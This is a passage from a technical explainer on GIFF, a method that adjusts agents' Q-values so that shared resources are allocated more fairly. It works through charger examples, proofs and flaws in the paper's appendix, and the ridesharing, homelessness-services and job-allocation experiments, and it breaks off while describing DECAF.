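Ideally, the arbitrator would try every possible joint allocation, add the resulting rewards to **Z** and see how much *F* changed. Ten agents with five actions each already have almost 10 million joint allocations. GIFF asks instead what would happen to *F* if one agent's action alone were added to the record:

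$$\Delta F_i(a) = F(\mathbf{Z} + Q_i(a)\,e_i) - F(\mathbf{Z}),$$

where $e_i$ means that only agent *i*'s entry changes. Ten agents with five actions need just 50 of these fairness gains. Their sum over the chosen actions, the surrogate, takes the place of the true joint change. Kumar and Yeoh prove that it never overstates that change for the four measures above, provided the Q-values are accurate and nobody loses payoff.

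The formula uses the Q-value instead of the reward because the arbitrator often doesn't know the reward function, and because an important action may bring no immediate reward. For example, a driver who heads for a busy district earns money only on arrival. The Q-value includes those later earnings, but it is a forecast. The calculation adds it to what the agent has already received, so an error in the forecast causes an error in the fairness gain.

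With negative variance, the fairness gain works out as

$$\Delta F_i(a) = \frac{2}{n}(\bar z - z_i)\,Q_i(a) - \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,Q_i(a)^2.$$

The first term is the Simple Incentives formula for drivers with the Q-value in place of the immediate reward. The second term accounts for overshooting, where a poor agent gains so much that it ends up far ahead of the rest. Simple Incentives ignores this possibility because it assumes that more income for a poor agent always helps. B's fairness gain stays positive until its Q-value reaches 16, because a charge worth 16 would leave B on 18 and A on 10, which is as unequal as before but with B ahead.

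GIFF needs only arithmetic at this step, while related methods train a model to estimate the effect on fairness. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn fairness values. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original policy frozen, as GIFF does, but trains a separate network on recorded behaviour to score each action for fairness.

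### The charger again, and why units matter

Leaving out a correction that comes later, GIFF's adjusted value is $(1-\beta)Q_i(a) + \beta\,\Delta F_i(a)$. As the earlier table showed, the variance rises from 16 to 36 if A charges and falls to 6.25 if B does, so the fairness gains are −20 for A and +9.75 for B. The adjusted values are

$$A:\ 4(1-\beta) - 20\beta, \qquad B:\ 3(1-\beta) + 9.75\beta.$$

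B gets the charger when 1 − β < 29.75β, or when β exceeds 1/30.75 (about 0.033). At β = 0.1, A's bid is 1.6 and B's is about 3.7.

The threshold depends on the measure chosen, as the earlier comparison with the worse-off vehicle's payoff showed. For some measures, it also changes if every payoff and Q-value is multiplied by 10.

| Measure | Gain if A charges | Gain if B charges | B charges once β exceeds | With everything 10 times larger |
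|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative variance | −20 | +9.75 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| α-fairness, α = 1 | +0.34 | +0.92 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Generalised Gini, weights ¾ and ¼ | +1 | +2.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Maximin | 0 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying every payoff by 10 makes the Q-values 10 times larger but the fairness gains 100 times larger, because variance grows with the square of the payoffs' scale. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) rejected variance as a fairness index for this reason in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*. If three users receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars, the variance (dividing by *n* − 1) is 4. The variance of the same amounts in cents is 40,000.

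Their solution was an index that doesn't depend on the scale, but the meaning of β would still change with the scale. With α = 1, the fairness gains in the table are already independent of scale, yet the threshold still moves because the Q-values they are compared with have grown. The threshold stays the same only if the fairness measure grows in proportion to the payoffs, as maximin and the generalised Gini function do. Chen and Hooker raise the same problem with adding a unitless measure to total utility, and they point out that matching the units still doesn't determine which weight to choose.

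The threshold also depends on the size of the group. Adding 998 vehicles to the example, each with a payoff of 6, leaves the average at 6. But one charge then has only a tiny effect on the variance of the whole fleet, so the threshold for B rises from 0.033 to 0.94. Simple Incentives avoids this by including 2/*n* in its weight.

These problems occur in practice. The suggested weights for FairNN, an earlier ridesharing method that trains its value function to reduce variance, range from 10 million to 10 billion for passengers but from 1/6 to 1 for drivers. Kumar and colleagues also noticed that a fixed weight loses its effect over time in FairNN, because one more ride hardly changes a long history. The same would happen with GIFF wherever **Z** records averages, such as service rates, rather than running totals.

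No choice of weight will make up for an unsuitable measure. Suppose both vehicles start from zero and the coordinator uses negative variance. A charges if β is below 0.36. Between 0.36 and 0.57, B charges instead, only because it gains less from charging and so creates less inequality. Above 0.57 neither vehicle charges, because leaving both batteries empty keeps the vehicles perfectly equal. Simple Incentives would add nothing here, because there is no past disparity to correct.

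### When every fairness gain is positive

α-fairness and the generalised Gini function with positive weights never favour an idle charger, because they rise whenever anybody receives more. This creates a different problem. A well-off agent that takes a resource always has a positive fairness gain, while passing, if it is worth nothing, has a gain of zero.

That does no harm when A and B bid for a free charger, because the arbitrator compares their gains. Both are positive, but B's is larger. It does cause a problem when a well-off agent must give something up before anyone else can use it. In the earlier job example, nobody earns in the step when the job changes hands. The fairness gain for that step is zero, so the holder keeps the job forever. Kumar and Yeoh note that a coordinator that optimized only for fairness would then get the same result as one that optimized only for the total.

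Suppose A is already plugged in and unplugging takes a whole step during which neither vehicle can charge. With α = 1, staying plugged in has an adjusted value of 4(1 − β) + 0.34β and unplugging has a value of 0, so A stays plugged in at every β, including 1.

GIFF deals with this through what Kumar and Yeoh call a counterfactual advantage correction. It compares the agent's fairness gain with the average gain if the same resource went to somebody else:

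$$F^{\text{adv}}_i(a) = \Delta F_i(a) - \frac{1}{m_a}\sum_{j \ne i} \Delta F_j(a).$$

The sum covers the $m_a$ other agents that could take action *a*, and each $\Delta F_j(a)$ uses agent *j*'s own Q-value and payoff record. A negative result means that the others would, on average, do more for fairness with the resource. GIFF then multiplies it by how much the agent stands to lose, measured as the difference between the Q-value of this action and that of its worst option:

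$$\Delta Q^{\text{adv}}_i(a) = F^{\text{adv}}_i(a)\,\Big(Q_i(a) - \min_{a'} Q_i(a')\Big).$$

Using this difference, and not the whole Q-value, keeps a general overestimate of the agent's prospects from inflating the correction. The complete adjusted value is

$$Q^{\text{GIFF}}_i(a) = (1-\beta)\,Q_i(a) + \beta\,\big[\Delta F_i(a) + \delta\,\Delta Q^{\text{adv}}_i(a)\big],$$

where δ, which is zero or more, sets the strength of the correction.

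Vehicle A, which is plugged in, has a fairness gain of 0.34, and B's would be 0.92, a difference of −0.58. A's Q-value for charging is 4 higher than its Q-value for unplugging, so the correction is −0.58 × 4, or −2.32. With δ = 0.5, the term in square brackets falls from 0.34 to −0.82, and A unplugs once β exceeds 0.83. With δ = 1, a β of 0.67 is enough. In the next step the charger is free and B can win it. The calculation works only if the designer counts B as able to take the charger, even though B can't start charging until A leaves.

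The correction is needed less with negative variance, which already penalises A for charging. In the original contest for a free charger, A's fairness gain is −20 and B's is 9.75, so A's correction is (−20 − 9.75) × 4 = −119 and B's is +89.25. Even with a δ of 0.1, the threshold for B drops from 0.033 to 0.019.

Numbers as large as −119 show that a suitable δ also depends on the units of the payoffs. The correction multiplies a fairness gain by a difference in Q-values, so under all four measures, making every payoff 10 times larger makes the correction grow 10 times more than the fairness gain it adjusts. Maximin and the generalised Gini function therefore keep their thresholds when payoffs are scaled up only if δ is zero or the coordinator reduces δ to match. Kumar and Yeoh found that δ values below 0.5 usually worked well, though the choice depended on the environment and the measure.

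Averaging over the other agents can also hide an agent that needs help. If A competes with 99 vehicles as well off as itself and one that is far behind, the average gain is close to A's own and the correction nearly disappears. Kumar and Yeoh suggest using the largest gain among the others instead, which would pick out the vehicle that is behind.

### The algorithm and its cost

In each round, GIFF goes through the following steps:

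1. The arbitrator collects the agents' Q-values and looks up the current payoff vector.
2. For every agent and action, it calculates the fairness gain.
3. If δ is above zero, it calculates the correction for each of them.
4. It combines the Q-value, fairness gain and correction into an adjusted value.
5. It solves the allocation program with the adjusted values in place of the Q-values.
6. The agents carry out their assigned actions, and the rewards they actually receive go into the payoff vector for the next round.

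With *n* agents and *m* actions each, step 2 takes *mn* calculations. Kumar and Yeoh estimate that the correction takes about *mn*², since each agent's action must be compared with every other agent. For 1,000 vehicles with 10 actions each, that is about 10 million evaluations of the fairness function, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint allocations. An arbitrator could reduce this further by storing the gains from step 2, because step 3 uses the same gains for the other agents and would then only have to average them. The arbitrator must still solve the allocation program, but it had to do that anyway.

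### Standing in for the other agents

The correction requires every agent's Q-values in one place, which can be difficult in a large or poorly connected system. In the longer version of their paper, Kumar and Yeoh offer an approximation in which each agent assumes that the others value an action exactly as it does:

$$Q_j(a) \approx Q_i(a).$$

An agent can then compute its adjusted values from its own Q-values and the shared payoff vector. Agents no longer need to exchange raw Q-values with each other, but they still have to send their adjusted values to the arbitrator so it can allocate the resource. The approximation helps little if the arbitrator has already collected the raw Q-values.

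In the original contest with negative variance, assuming the other vehicle's payoff does little harm. A assumes that B would also get 4 from charging, which changes A's correction from −119 to −128. B assumes that A would get 3, which reduces B's correction from 89.25 to 72. The corrections keep the same signs because they depend mainly on the difference between the vehicles' past payoffs, which both know exactly.

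The assumption is reasonable when a resource is worth about the same to everyone, as in the job example, where any holder earns 1 per step. It is poor when the value depends on who gets the resource. For example, a passenger is worth more to a driver around the corner than to one across the city, even if both use the same value function.

Suppose B's battery is nearly full, so charging is worth only 0.5 to it. A is plugged in again, α is 1, β is 0.9 and δ is 0.5. With B's true value, B's fairness gain would be 0.22, less than A's 0.34, so the correction would favour A, and A would stay plugged in. Under the approximation, A assumes B would get 4 from the charger, so B's fairness gain becomes 1.10. A's adjusted value for charging drops to −0.67, below the zero for unplugging, so A unplugs and gives up a charge worth 4. Both vehicles lose a step, and the charger then goes to B, which gets 0.5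 from it.

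## What can be proved about such an intervention?

GIFF approximates the true joint change in fairness with a surrogate, the sum of the separate fairness gains. Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for the four measures described earlier, the surrogate never exceeds the true change. They also prove that raising the fairness weight β never lowers the surrogate. Neither result is about the total payoff.

The version of the paper published at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, states both theorems and sketches their proofs in a few lines. A longer version gives the proofs in an appendix. Some steps in the appendix are wrong, though both theorems are correct.

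### A lower bound on the change in fairness

Let $y_i \ge 0$ be the amount agent *i* gains in a round. The first theorem states that

$$F(\mathbf{Z}+y) - F(\mathbf{Z}) \;\ge\; \sum_i \big[F(\mathbf{Z}+y_i e_i) - F(\mathbf{Z})\big].$$

The left side is the true joint change and the right side is the surrogate. Kumar and Yeoh call the difference the slack.

For negative variance, a few lines of algebra give the slack exactly. Let *T* be the sum of the current payoffs and *Y* the sum of the increments. Negative variance can be rewritten as

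$$F(\mathbf{Z}) = \frac{T^2}{n^2} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^2.$$

The second part has one term per agent, so its separate changes add up exactly to its joint change. Any slack must come from the first part. Granting all the increments at once raises $T^2$ by $2TY + Y^2$, whereas granting them separately and adding up the results gives $2TY + \sum_i y_i^2$. What remains after subtracting is twice the sum of the products of every pair of increments. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

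$$\text{slack} = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} y_i\,y_j,$$

which cannot be negative if none of the increments is.

Suppose a second charger opens, so that A and B can both charge. Their payoffs are 10 and 2, and their increments are 4 and 3. The separate fairness gains are again −20 and +9.75, so the surrogate is −10.25. When both charge, the payoffs become 14 and 5 and the variance rises from 16 to 20.25, so fairness changes by −4.25. The slack is the difference between −4.25 and −10.25, which is 6. This matches the formula, which gives (2/4) × 4 × 3 = 6.

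The surrogate is too pessimistic because it counts each vehicle's gain as if the other vehicle gained nothing. If only A charged, the gap between the vehicles would widen from 8 to 12, but when B charges too, it widens only to 9. With a single charger, only one vehicle can gain, so the surrogate is exact.

The amount of slack depends on the measure and the starting payoffs. The table compares the two vehicles' original position with one in which both start from 2. Both vehicles charge in every case.

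| Measure | Surrogate from (10, 2) | True change from (10, 2) | Surrogate from (2, 2) | True change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative variance | −10.25 | −4.25 | −6.25 | −0.25 |
| α-fairness, α = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Generalised Gini, weights ¾ and ¼ | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Maximin | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The zero for maximin is a practical problem. When two agents tie for last place, raising either one alone leaves the other at the bottom, so every fairness gain is zero. For example, three vehicles might have payoffs of 10, 2 and 2, and Q-values for charging of 4, 3 and 3, with two chargers free. Giving the chargers to the two poorer vehicles would raise the lowest payoff from 2 to 5. But without the correction term, GIFF gives one charger to the richest vehicle at every β below 1, because only the Q-values differ. A fleet whose vehicles all start from zero begins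 with such a tie.

### Why the bound holds

All four measures are supermodular, which means that raising one agent's payoff never reduces the fairness gained by raising another's. For any two different agents *i* and *j* and any nonnegative amounts *a* and *b*,

$$F(\mathbf{Z}+a e_i+b e_j) - F(\mathbf{Z}+a e_i) \;\ge\; F(\mathbf{Z}+b e_j) - F(\mathbf{Z}).$$

The lower bound says that the true joint change in fairness is at least the sum of the agents' separate gains. If the increments are granted one at a time, the changes in fairness at each step add up to the joint change. When an agent receives its increment, the others' payoffs are no lower than at the start, so its step adds at least as much as its separate fairness gain. *Beyond Correlation* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2013) states the same inequality for two variables as the basic link between supermodularity and interdependence.

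Each measure has the property for a simple reason:

- Under α-fairness, an agent's contribution depends only on its own payoff. The others make no difference, so the surrogate is exact.
- Under negative variance, extra payoff helps more the further an agent is below the average. Raising somebody else raises the average.
- Under the generalised Gini function, extra payoff counts according to the agent's rank, and lower ranks have at least as much weight. Raising somebody else can push an agent down the ranking but never up it.
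- Maximin is the generalised Gini function with all the weight on the lowest rank, so the same argument applies.

Bach (2015), in *Submodular Functions*, gives this test: a smooth function is supermodular exactly when its second derivative with respect to any two different payoffs is never negative. The signs are reversed here because he studies submodularity, the mirror image of supermodularity. For negative variance this second derivative is 2/*n*², which is also the coefficient in the slack formula. For α-fairness it is zero. The other two measures have kinks where agents change rank, but Bach covers them with a separate proof for Lovász extensions. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) defines these as functions that sort their inputs before weighting them.

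Economists have used supermodular functions to represent a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose two people each have an even chance of winning 6 or nothing. In a tournament exactly one of them wins, so the variance between their winnings is always 9. If each tosses a separate coin, they win the same amount half the time, and the average variance is 4.5. Each person's chances are the same in both schemes. Meyer and Strulovici prove that independent draws do at least as well as a tournament, on average, under every welfare function that is supermodular and treats people alike. α-fairness gives both schemes the same average score because that average doesn't depend on whether people win together.

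Some reasonable fairness measures, however, are not supermodular, and the charger example shows that the Gini coefficient, which divides the average gap between agents by their average payoff, is one of them. At payoffs of 10 and 2 it is 0.333. It rises to 0.375 if only A charges and falls to 0.167 if only B does, so the separate gains in fairness are −0.042 and +0.167, which sum to a surrogate of 0.125. If both charge, the coefficient falls to 0.237, so the true gain is only 0.096 and the surrogate overstates it. The generalised Gini function, despite its similar name, involves no division and does satisfy the bound.

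### Errors in the longer version's proofs

The appendix treats each measure separately, without using supermodularity. For the generalised Gini function, it breaks the problem into sums of the *k* lowest payoffs. The proof assumes that an agent among the lowest *k* stays there however much it gains.

With payoffs of 0 and 1, increments of 5 and 0, and *k* = 1, the appendix says that raising the first agent by 5 raises the lowest payoff by 5. It rises by only 1, because the second agent is now at the bottom. The appendix's lower bound of 5 on the joint change is wrong for the same reason, since the true change is again 1. The two sides are equal here, so this is not a counterexample to the theorem, but it shows that the appendix's argument does not prove it. The theorem can be proved from supermodularity instead.

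The appendix also gives formulas for the slack, two of which are wrong. When several agents tie for the lowest payoff, it takes the maximin slack to be the smaller of the tied agents' smallest increment and the gap between their payoff and the next one up. For payoffs of 0, 0 and 1 and increments of 3 each, that gives 1. The correct slack is 3, because the lowest payoff rises from 0 to 3 while the surrogate stays at 0. The error arises because the formula uses the third agent's old payoff of 1, and using its new payoff of 4 fixes it.

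For the generalised Gini function, the slack is zero if no agent's increment would change the ranking by payoff on its own. The appendix claims that it is enough for the ranking to be the same at the end of the round as at the start, but this is not sufficient. If two agents with payoffs of 0 and 1 each gain 5, with weights of ¾ on the lower payoff and ¼ on the higher, the ranking is unchanged and the true gain is 5. The surrogate is only 3, because the first agent's increment alone would move it past the second.

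Neither error affects the lower bound, but both matter to anyone who uses the formulas for an upper bound, as the appendix recommends for auditing the system. In the maximin example, an auditor would expect a gain between 0 and 1 but observe 3.

### Raising β never lowers the surrogate

The second theorem is about the arbitrator's choice. Without the correction term, the arbitrator maximises (1 − β)*U* + β*S*, where *U* is the sum of the Q-values and *S* is the surrogate. Dividing by 1 − β doesn't change which allocation scores highest, so this is equivalent to maximising *U* + θ*S*, where θ = β/(1 − β) grows with β.

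Let *X* be the allocation chosen at a lower weight θ₁ and *Y* the one chosen at a higher weight θ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$U(X) + \theta_1 S(X) \ge U(Y) + \theta_1 S(Y),$$
$$U(Y) + \theta_2 S(Y) \ge U(X) + \theta_2 S(X).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the *U* terms and leaves

$$(\theta_2 - \theta_1)\,\big(S(Y) - S(X)\big) \ge 0.$$

Since θ₂ is larger than θ₁, *S*(*Y*) is at least *S*(*X*). By the first line, *U*(*Y*) is then at most *U*(*X*), so a higher β never increases the predicted total either. When A and B shared one charger and the measure was negative variance, raising β above 0.033 increased the surrogate from −20 to +9.75 and lowered the sum of Q-values from 4 to 3.

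The theorem holds for any score that the arbitrator adds to the total with a growing weight, including one based on the Gini coefficient, because the proof assumes nothing about fairness. Its relevance to real fairness therefore depends on how closely the surrogate score tracks fairness.

### How a higher β can make the division less fair

With negative variance, the surrogate can improve while the division gets worse. Start both vehicles at 2 and give them a charger each, with charging again worth 4 to A and 3 to B. Nobody has to give anything up for the other to charge. GIFF without the correction does the following:

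| β | Who charges | Final payoffs | Surrogate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Both | (6, 5) | −6.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.57 | B only | (2, 5) | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| Above 0.57 | Neither | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate rises at each step, as the theorem requires. But if a coordinator raises β from 0.4 to 0.55 to make the division fairer, the variance becomes nine times as large and the vehicles' combined gain falls from 7 to 3. An arbitrator that used the true joint change would let both vehicles charge until β reached about 0.97.

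Kumar and Yeoh show that true fairness must rise if the surrogate rises by more than the slack of the allocation being replaced, which rules out such reversals. This is because the new allocation is at least as fair as its surrogate indicates, and the old one was fairer than its surrogate by exactly the slack. In the example, the first switch raises the surrogate by 4 while the slack of the old allocation is 6, so the condition doesn't hold. Under α-fairness the slack is always zero, so any switch that raises the surrogate also raises true fairness. A coordinator who wants to control fairness reliably through β therefore has a good reason to prefer α-fairness to variance.

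The surrogate's slack depends on the average increment, so it does not shrink as the group grows. For example, if 1,000 vehicles with equal payoffs each gain 3, their payoffs remain equal, but the surrogate for negative variance is almost −9.

The correction term removes even the guarantee about the surrogate. In the earlier example, vehicle A is plugged in and can free the charger only by giving up a step. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, A stays plugged in at β = 0.8, where the surrogate is 0.34. At β = 0.9 it unplugs, and the surrogate falls to 0. Unplugging may well be the right decision, since B can charge in the next step, but the theorem doesn't support it. The exchange argument still works for the sum of the surrogate and the correction, but that sum is not a lower bound on anything the coordinator cares about.

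### From one round to many

If the lower bound holds in every round, the changes can be added up. After *T* rounds,

$$F(\mathbf{Z}_T) - F(\mathbf{Z}_0) \ge \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} S^{(t)},$$

where $S^{(t)}$ is the surrogate in round *t*. This is a floor on progress and not a promise of it, because under negative variance the surrogates may all be negative.

The appendix suggests two practical uses for the bound. Because the surrogate is a sum over individual assignments, the arbitrator can add a constraint such as *S* ≥ ε to its allocation program and guarantee that fairness rises by at least ε in the round. However, such a constraint can also rule out acceptable allocations. In the example where each vehicle has its own charger, a rule that the variance may rise by no more than 1 would leave both vehicles uncharged, although letting both charge raises it by only 0.25. The second use is monitoring.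 If fairness changes by less than the surrogate predicted, either an assumption has failed or the code has a bug.

No such total exists for β. The second theorem compares two weights in a single round, given the same payoff record and available allocations. Once two weights have produced different allocations, their payoff records differ and the theorem no longer applies, so a coordinator cannot use it to conclude that a month at β = 0.5 will end more fairly than a month at β = 0.3.

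### What the proofs assume

The lower bound assumes that no agent loses payoff. Kumar and Yeoh defend this on the grounds that receiving more of a resource doesn't make an agent worse off. That is reasonable for agents that receive some of the resource, but the assumption also covers agents that receive none. If A gains 4 while B loses 1 by waiting, the slack under negative variance is (2/4) × 4 × (−1) = −2, so the surrogate overstates the true change by 2. The bound can fail in this way when some agents gain and others lose, but it holds if everyone loses.

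The proofs also assume that each Q-value equals the amount the agent's payoff rises in that round. Kumar and Yeoh argue that well-trained models, validated simulators and engineered scoring functions can supply accurate values. But a Q-value is a forecast of all future reward, and even a perfect forecast is usually not the same number as this round's increment. Suppose B needs one step to reach the charger and a second to charge. Ignoring discounting, its Q-value is 3 in both steps. The surrogate is +9.75 each time, or 19.5 in total, while the true improvement is 9.75 and arrives only in the second step. The appendix acknowledges the simplification and replies that the predicted fairness will still arrive, only later. That may be true of one decision, but the sum over rounds counts the same charge twice. (Learned Q-values can also become inaccurate as agents change their behaviour.)

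A further condition is that every increment must go to a different entry in the payoff vector. Kumar and Yeoh's framework also allows entries to stand for groups, and then several members may gain in the same round. Suppose the entries of 10 and 2 belong to two taxi companies, and two of the second company's cars gain 3 each. Each car's separate gain is +9.75, so the surrogate is 19.5, but the true change, from (10, 2) to (10, 8), is 15. The surrogate is no longer exact for α-fairness either. With α = 1 it is 1.83, while the true gain is 1.39. Supermodularity limits how gains to different entries interact, but successive gains to one entry usually bring diminishing returns.

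None of Kumar and Yeoh's experiments clearly meets every condition for the lower bound.

| Experiment | Is the measure one of the four? | At most one increment per entry? | Does the Q-value equal the round's increment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridesharing, drivers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ridesharing, passengers | Yes | No | No |
| Homelessness services | No | No | No |
| Job allocation | Yes | Yes | Only if it counts a single step |

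In the ridesharing experiment, a driver's record is the number of trips so far, while the Q-value also includes what the vehicle is likely to do later. When the payoffs are passenger groups' service rates, several vehicles can serve the same group in one round, and an unserved request lowers the group's rate.

The homelessness experiment assigns households to services and uses the Gini coefficient, for which the bound can fail. The payoffs are each group's average risk of returning to homelessness. A new household raises or lowers its group's average depending on whether its own risk is above or below that average, so some averages can rise while others fall in the same round.

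Of the experiments, job allocation comes closest to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Only one agent can earn in a step, so if the Q-value is just that step's reward, the surrogate is exact. But all the turn-taking in the experiment depends on a δ above zero, which the second theorem doesn't cover. That theorem does apply to single rounds of the other experiments when δ is zero, but the published results compare whole runs.

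## How well does it work, and how does it compare with learning fairness directly?

GIFF's three experiments don't fully meet the assumptions behind its proofs, so the case for the method depends on how it performed. Kumar and Yeoh tested it on taxis in Manhattan, households seeking homelessness services, and four agents sharing one job. Each time they aimed to improve fairness, and any loss in the total counted against the method.

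### Ridesharing

The baseline was Simple Incentives, which Kumar and colleagues had tested on a simulated fleet of 1,000 taxis, using 24 hours of demand from New York's taxi records. Each passenger request was worth 1, so the total was the number of requests served. They added the incentives to four existing dispatchers and looked for the fairest result that kept at least 95 per cent of the original service rate. Service to passengers became more equal with all four dispatchers, and drivers' incomes became more equal with all except the one that had no arbitrator.

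They also directly compared adjusting existing values with training for fairness, using FairNN as the trained method. For passengers, SI(+), the version of Simple Incentives that gives bonuses but no penalties, achieved similar fairness to FairNN while serving many more requests. FairNN did better only than the version with penalties, and only at settings where about 65 per cent of passengers got a ride. For drivers, both versions of Simple Incentives did better than FairNN, which also needed a new training run for every fairness weight. These results clearly favour adjustment, but they come from a comparison with one older method in one city.

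Combining passenger and driver incentives beat the original dispatcher on all five measures in 15 of the 175 settings tried, all with small weights. The measures were the service rate, two measures of passenger fairness and two of driver fairness. A bonus can raise the service rate only if the original values were imperfect, because a dispatcher with perfect values would already serve as many people as possible. With so many settings, some of the wins may also be luck.

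For GIFF, Kumar and Yeoh reused the code and pre-trained Q-values from this earlier work, so any difference between the methods comes from the adjustment, not from better forecasts. They again simulated 1,000 vehicles, this time from 8 am to noon. Fairness again meant low variance, either in trips per driver or in service rates across passenger groups.

GIFF balanced fairness and service better than Simple Incentives for both passengers and drivers, though the advantage was much clearer for drivers. For passengers, SI(+), the version of Simple Incentives without penalties, did slightly better than standard GIFF, and GIFF matched it only when Kumar and Yeoh removed GIFF's penalties too. They present these results as curves and don't give a percentage for the gain.

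### Why bonuses alone can backfire

The most surprising result is that increasing the weight of SI(+) eventually made drivers' trip counts more unequal than they were with no intervention. Kumar and Yeoh don't isolate the cause, but the formula may explain it.

Suppose drivers' average income is 0.6 on a scale where the top earner has 1, and the fairness weight is 40. A driver with an income of 0.9 bids 3 for a one-passenger trip. Simple Incentives adds 40 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −12, which lowers the bid to −9 and keeps the driver idle while others catch up. SI(+) removes the penalty, so the bid stays at 3, as it would for a driver only just above the average. The arbitrator therefore cannot favour the lower earner of the two.

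The bonus distorts the choices of poorer drivers. A driver on 0.4 can take one passenger downtown, for a score of 5, or two passengers to a quiet suburb, for a score of 3. The downtown trip scores higher because more work is likely to follow. But the bonus adds 8 per passenger, so the scores become 13 and 19 and the driver goes to the suburb. Richer drivers receive no bonus, so they keep following the forecasts to the busy areas. A large enough weight can therefore leave poorer drivers further behind.

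Simple Incentives distorts poorer drivers' choices in the same way, but its penalties stop the richer drivers from pulling ahead. GIFF also has penalties, and it bases its bonus on the full Q-value, so the downtown trip would also earn the larger bonus unless it pushed the driver far past the average. In earlier work, Kumar and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 20 and found that SI(+) offered the better trade-off. They also noted that extreme fairness might be impossible without penalising those who are ahead.

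### Homelessness services

The second experiment uses records of 13,940 households and four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing and prevention. It has no learning agents. For each household and service, a statistical model had already estimated the probability that the household would become homeless again, and Kumar and Yeoh used the negative of that probability in place of a Q-value. They grouped households by the 30-day period in which they arrived, and an arbitrator assigned services to everyone in each group at once.

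The number of places matched the historical record: 6,202 for prevention, 4,441 in emergency shelters, 2,451 in transitional housing and 846 for rapid rehousing. The total, 13,940, equals the number of households, so every household got a place and the arbitrator could not make the outcome look fairer by leaving places empty.

Fairness meant similar average risks across demographic groups, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Kumar and Yeoh repeated the experiment with 38 ways of grouping the households, such as by race, family size or disability. They reported two figures:

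- **The price of fairness** is the total risk of returning to homelessness divided by the total without any fairness adjustment. If the expected number of returns rose from 4,000 to 4,200, the price would be 1.05.
- **The benefit of fairness** is the percentage fall in the Gini coefficient. A fall from 0.10 to 0.04 would be a benefit of 60 per cent.

GIFF achieved a benefit of 60 per cent on 90 per cent of the groupings. Kumar and Yeoh plot benefits against a range of price limits, but they don't say which limit the 60 per cent figure refers to. They compared GIFF with SI-X, a version of Simple Incentives that they adapted for this task. GIFF had the higher average benefit. When GIFF did worse than SI-X, the gap was usually small, but SI-X sometimes trailed GIFF by more than 40 percentage points.

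The Gini coefficient is an awkward choice here because it measures the distribution of something harmful. If two groups of equal size have risks of 20 and 30 per cent, the coefficient is 0.10. Raising both risks by 1.25 percentage points leaves the gap unchanged but lowers the coefficient by about 5 per cent, because the average is higher. This effect can't explain GIFF's result, since a 60 per cent fall would require total risk to rise by 150 per cent. A bigger concern is that the coefficient also falls if the safer group gets worse services. Raising that group's risk from 20 to 26 per cent would lower the coefficient by 64 per cent and increase total risk by 12 per cent, without helping anyone.

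SI-X can reward offering a group with below-average risk a service that raises its risk. Its bonus is the average risk minus the group's risk, multiplied by the risk under the proposed service minus the group's risk. If the average is 0.30, a group at 0.20 that is offered a service with a risk of 0.35 gets a bonus of 0.10 × 0.15, or +0.015. The appendix to the longer version of the GIFF paper describes the incentive in this case as negative, but it is positive.

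The 38 groupings are also weaker evidence than 38 independent tests would be, because they divide up the same households. And the evaluation scored the assignments using the same risk estimates that guided them. If the model underestimates the risk of a service for some households, the arbitrator will tend to assign them to it, and the evaluation will count the mistake as a success.

### Four agents and one job

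The job experiment tests whether GIFF can make an agent give something up. Over 100 steps, greedy play earns a total of 100 and constant turn-taking earns 50, because each handover uses up a step. The best equal division earns 96 and needs only three handovers.

Kumar and Yeoh used α-fairness and the generalised Gini function, under which the first agent never gives up the job unless GIFF includes the correction term. With this term, GIFF came close to the best schedule under α-fairness at a δ of about 0.1. Under the generalised Gini function, the correction began to have an effect at a δ of about 0.3. A range of settings then gave both a high total and a fair division, but raising both β and δ further made the agents take turns constantly, which gave a much lower total.

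Kumar and Yeoh stress that they found these settings through a simple search "without any information about the time horizon". The formula doesn't use the number of steps left, but the search scored complete 100-step runs, so the length of the task influenced which settings scored best.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. In it, α and β are 1, δ is 0.1, holding the job is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. Each agent starts with a payoff of 1 because α-fairness takes the logarithm of payoffs when α is 1, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The holder leaves when the adjusted value of staying falls below zero, and the job then goes to the agent with the lowest payoff.

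| | Earned in 100 steps | Earned in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 15 | 467 |
| Second agent | 22 | 230 |
| Third agent | 40 | 40 |
| Fourth agent | 20 | 258 |
| Total | 97 | 995 |
| Each agent's share under the best equal schedule | 24 | 249 |

The total payoff is excellent over both 100 and 1,000 steps. The division is uneven but tolerable over 100 steps, with the third agent doing best, but over 1,000 steps that agent gets less than a sixth of an equal share. As payoffs grow, the logarithm makes each further unit matter less, so the holders wait increasingly long before leaving. A coordinator who had tuned δ on the short task would need to tune it again for the long one.

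### Three ways to learn fairness

Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, give the latest results for DECAF, which learns the effects of actions on fairness through training. It works with the same kind of arbitrator as GIFF. After each allocation, DECAF measures how much fairness has changed and divides that change among the agents as a fairness reward. They tested three ways of learning from it:

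- **Joint training** uses one neural network. It learns a single value from a weighted mix of ordinary reward and fairness reward, so a different β requires a new network.
- **Split training** uses two networks, one for ordinary reward and one for fairness. The arbitrator combines their outputs, so the coordinator can change β later.
- **Fairness-only training** keeps an existing set of Q-values fixed and trains only the fairness network. This suits a coordinator who has been given a black-box utility function, meaning one that it can use but not alter.

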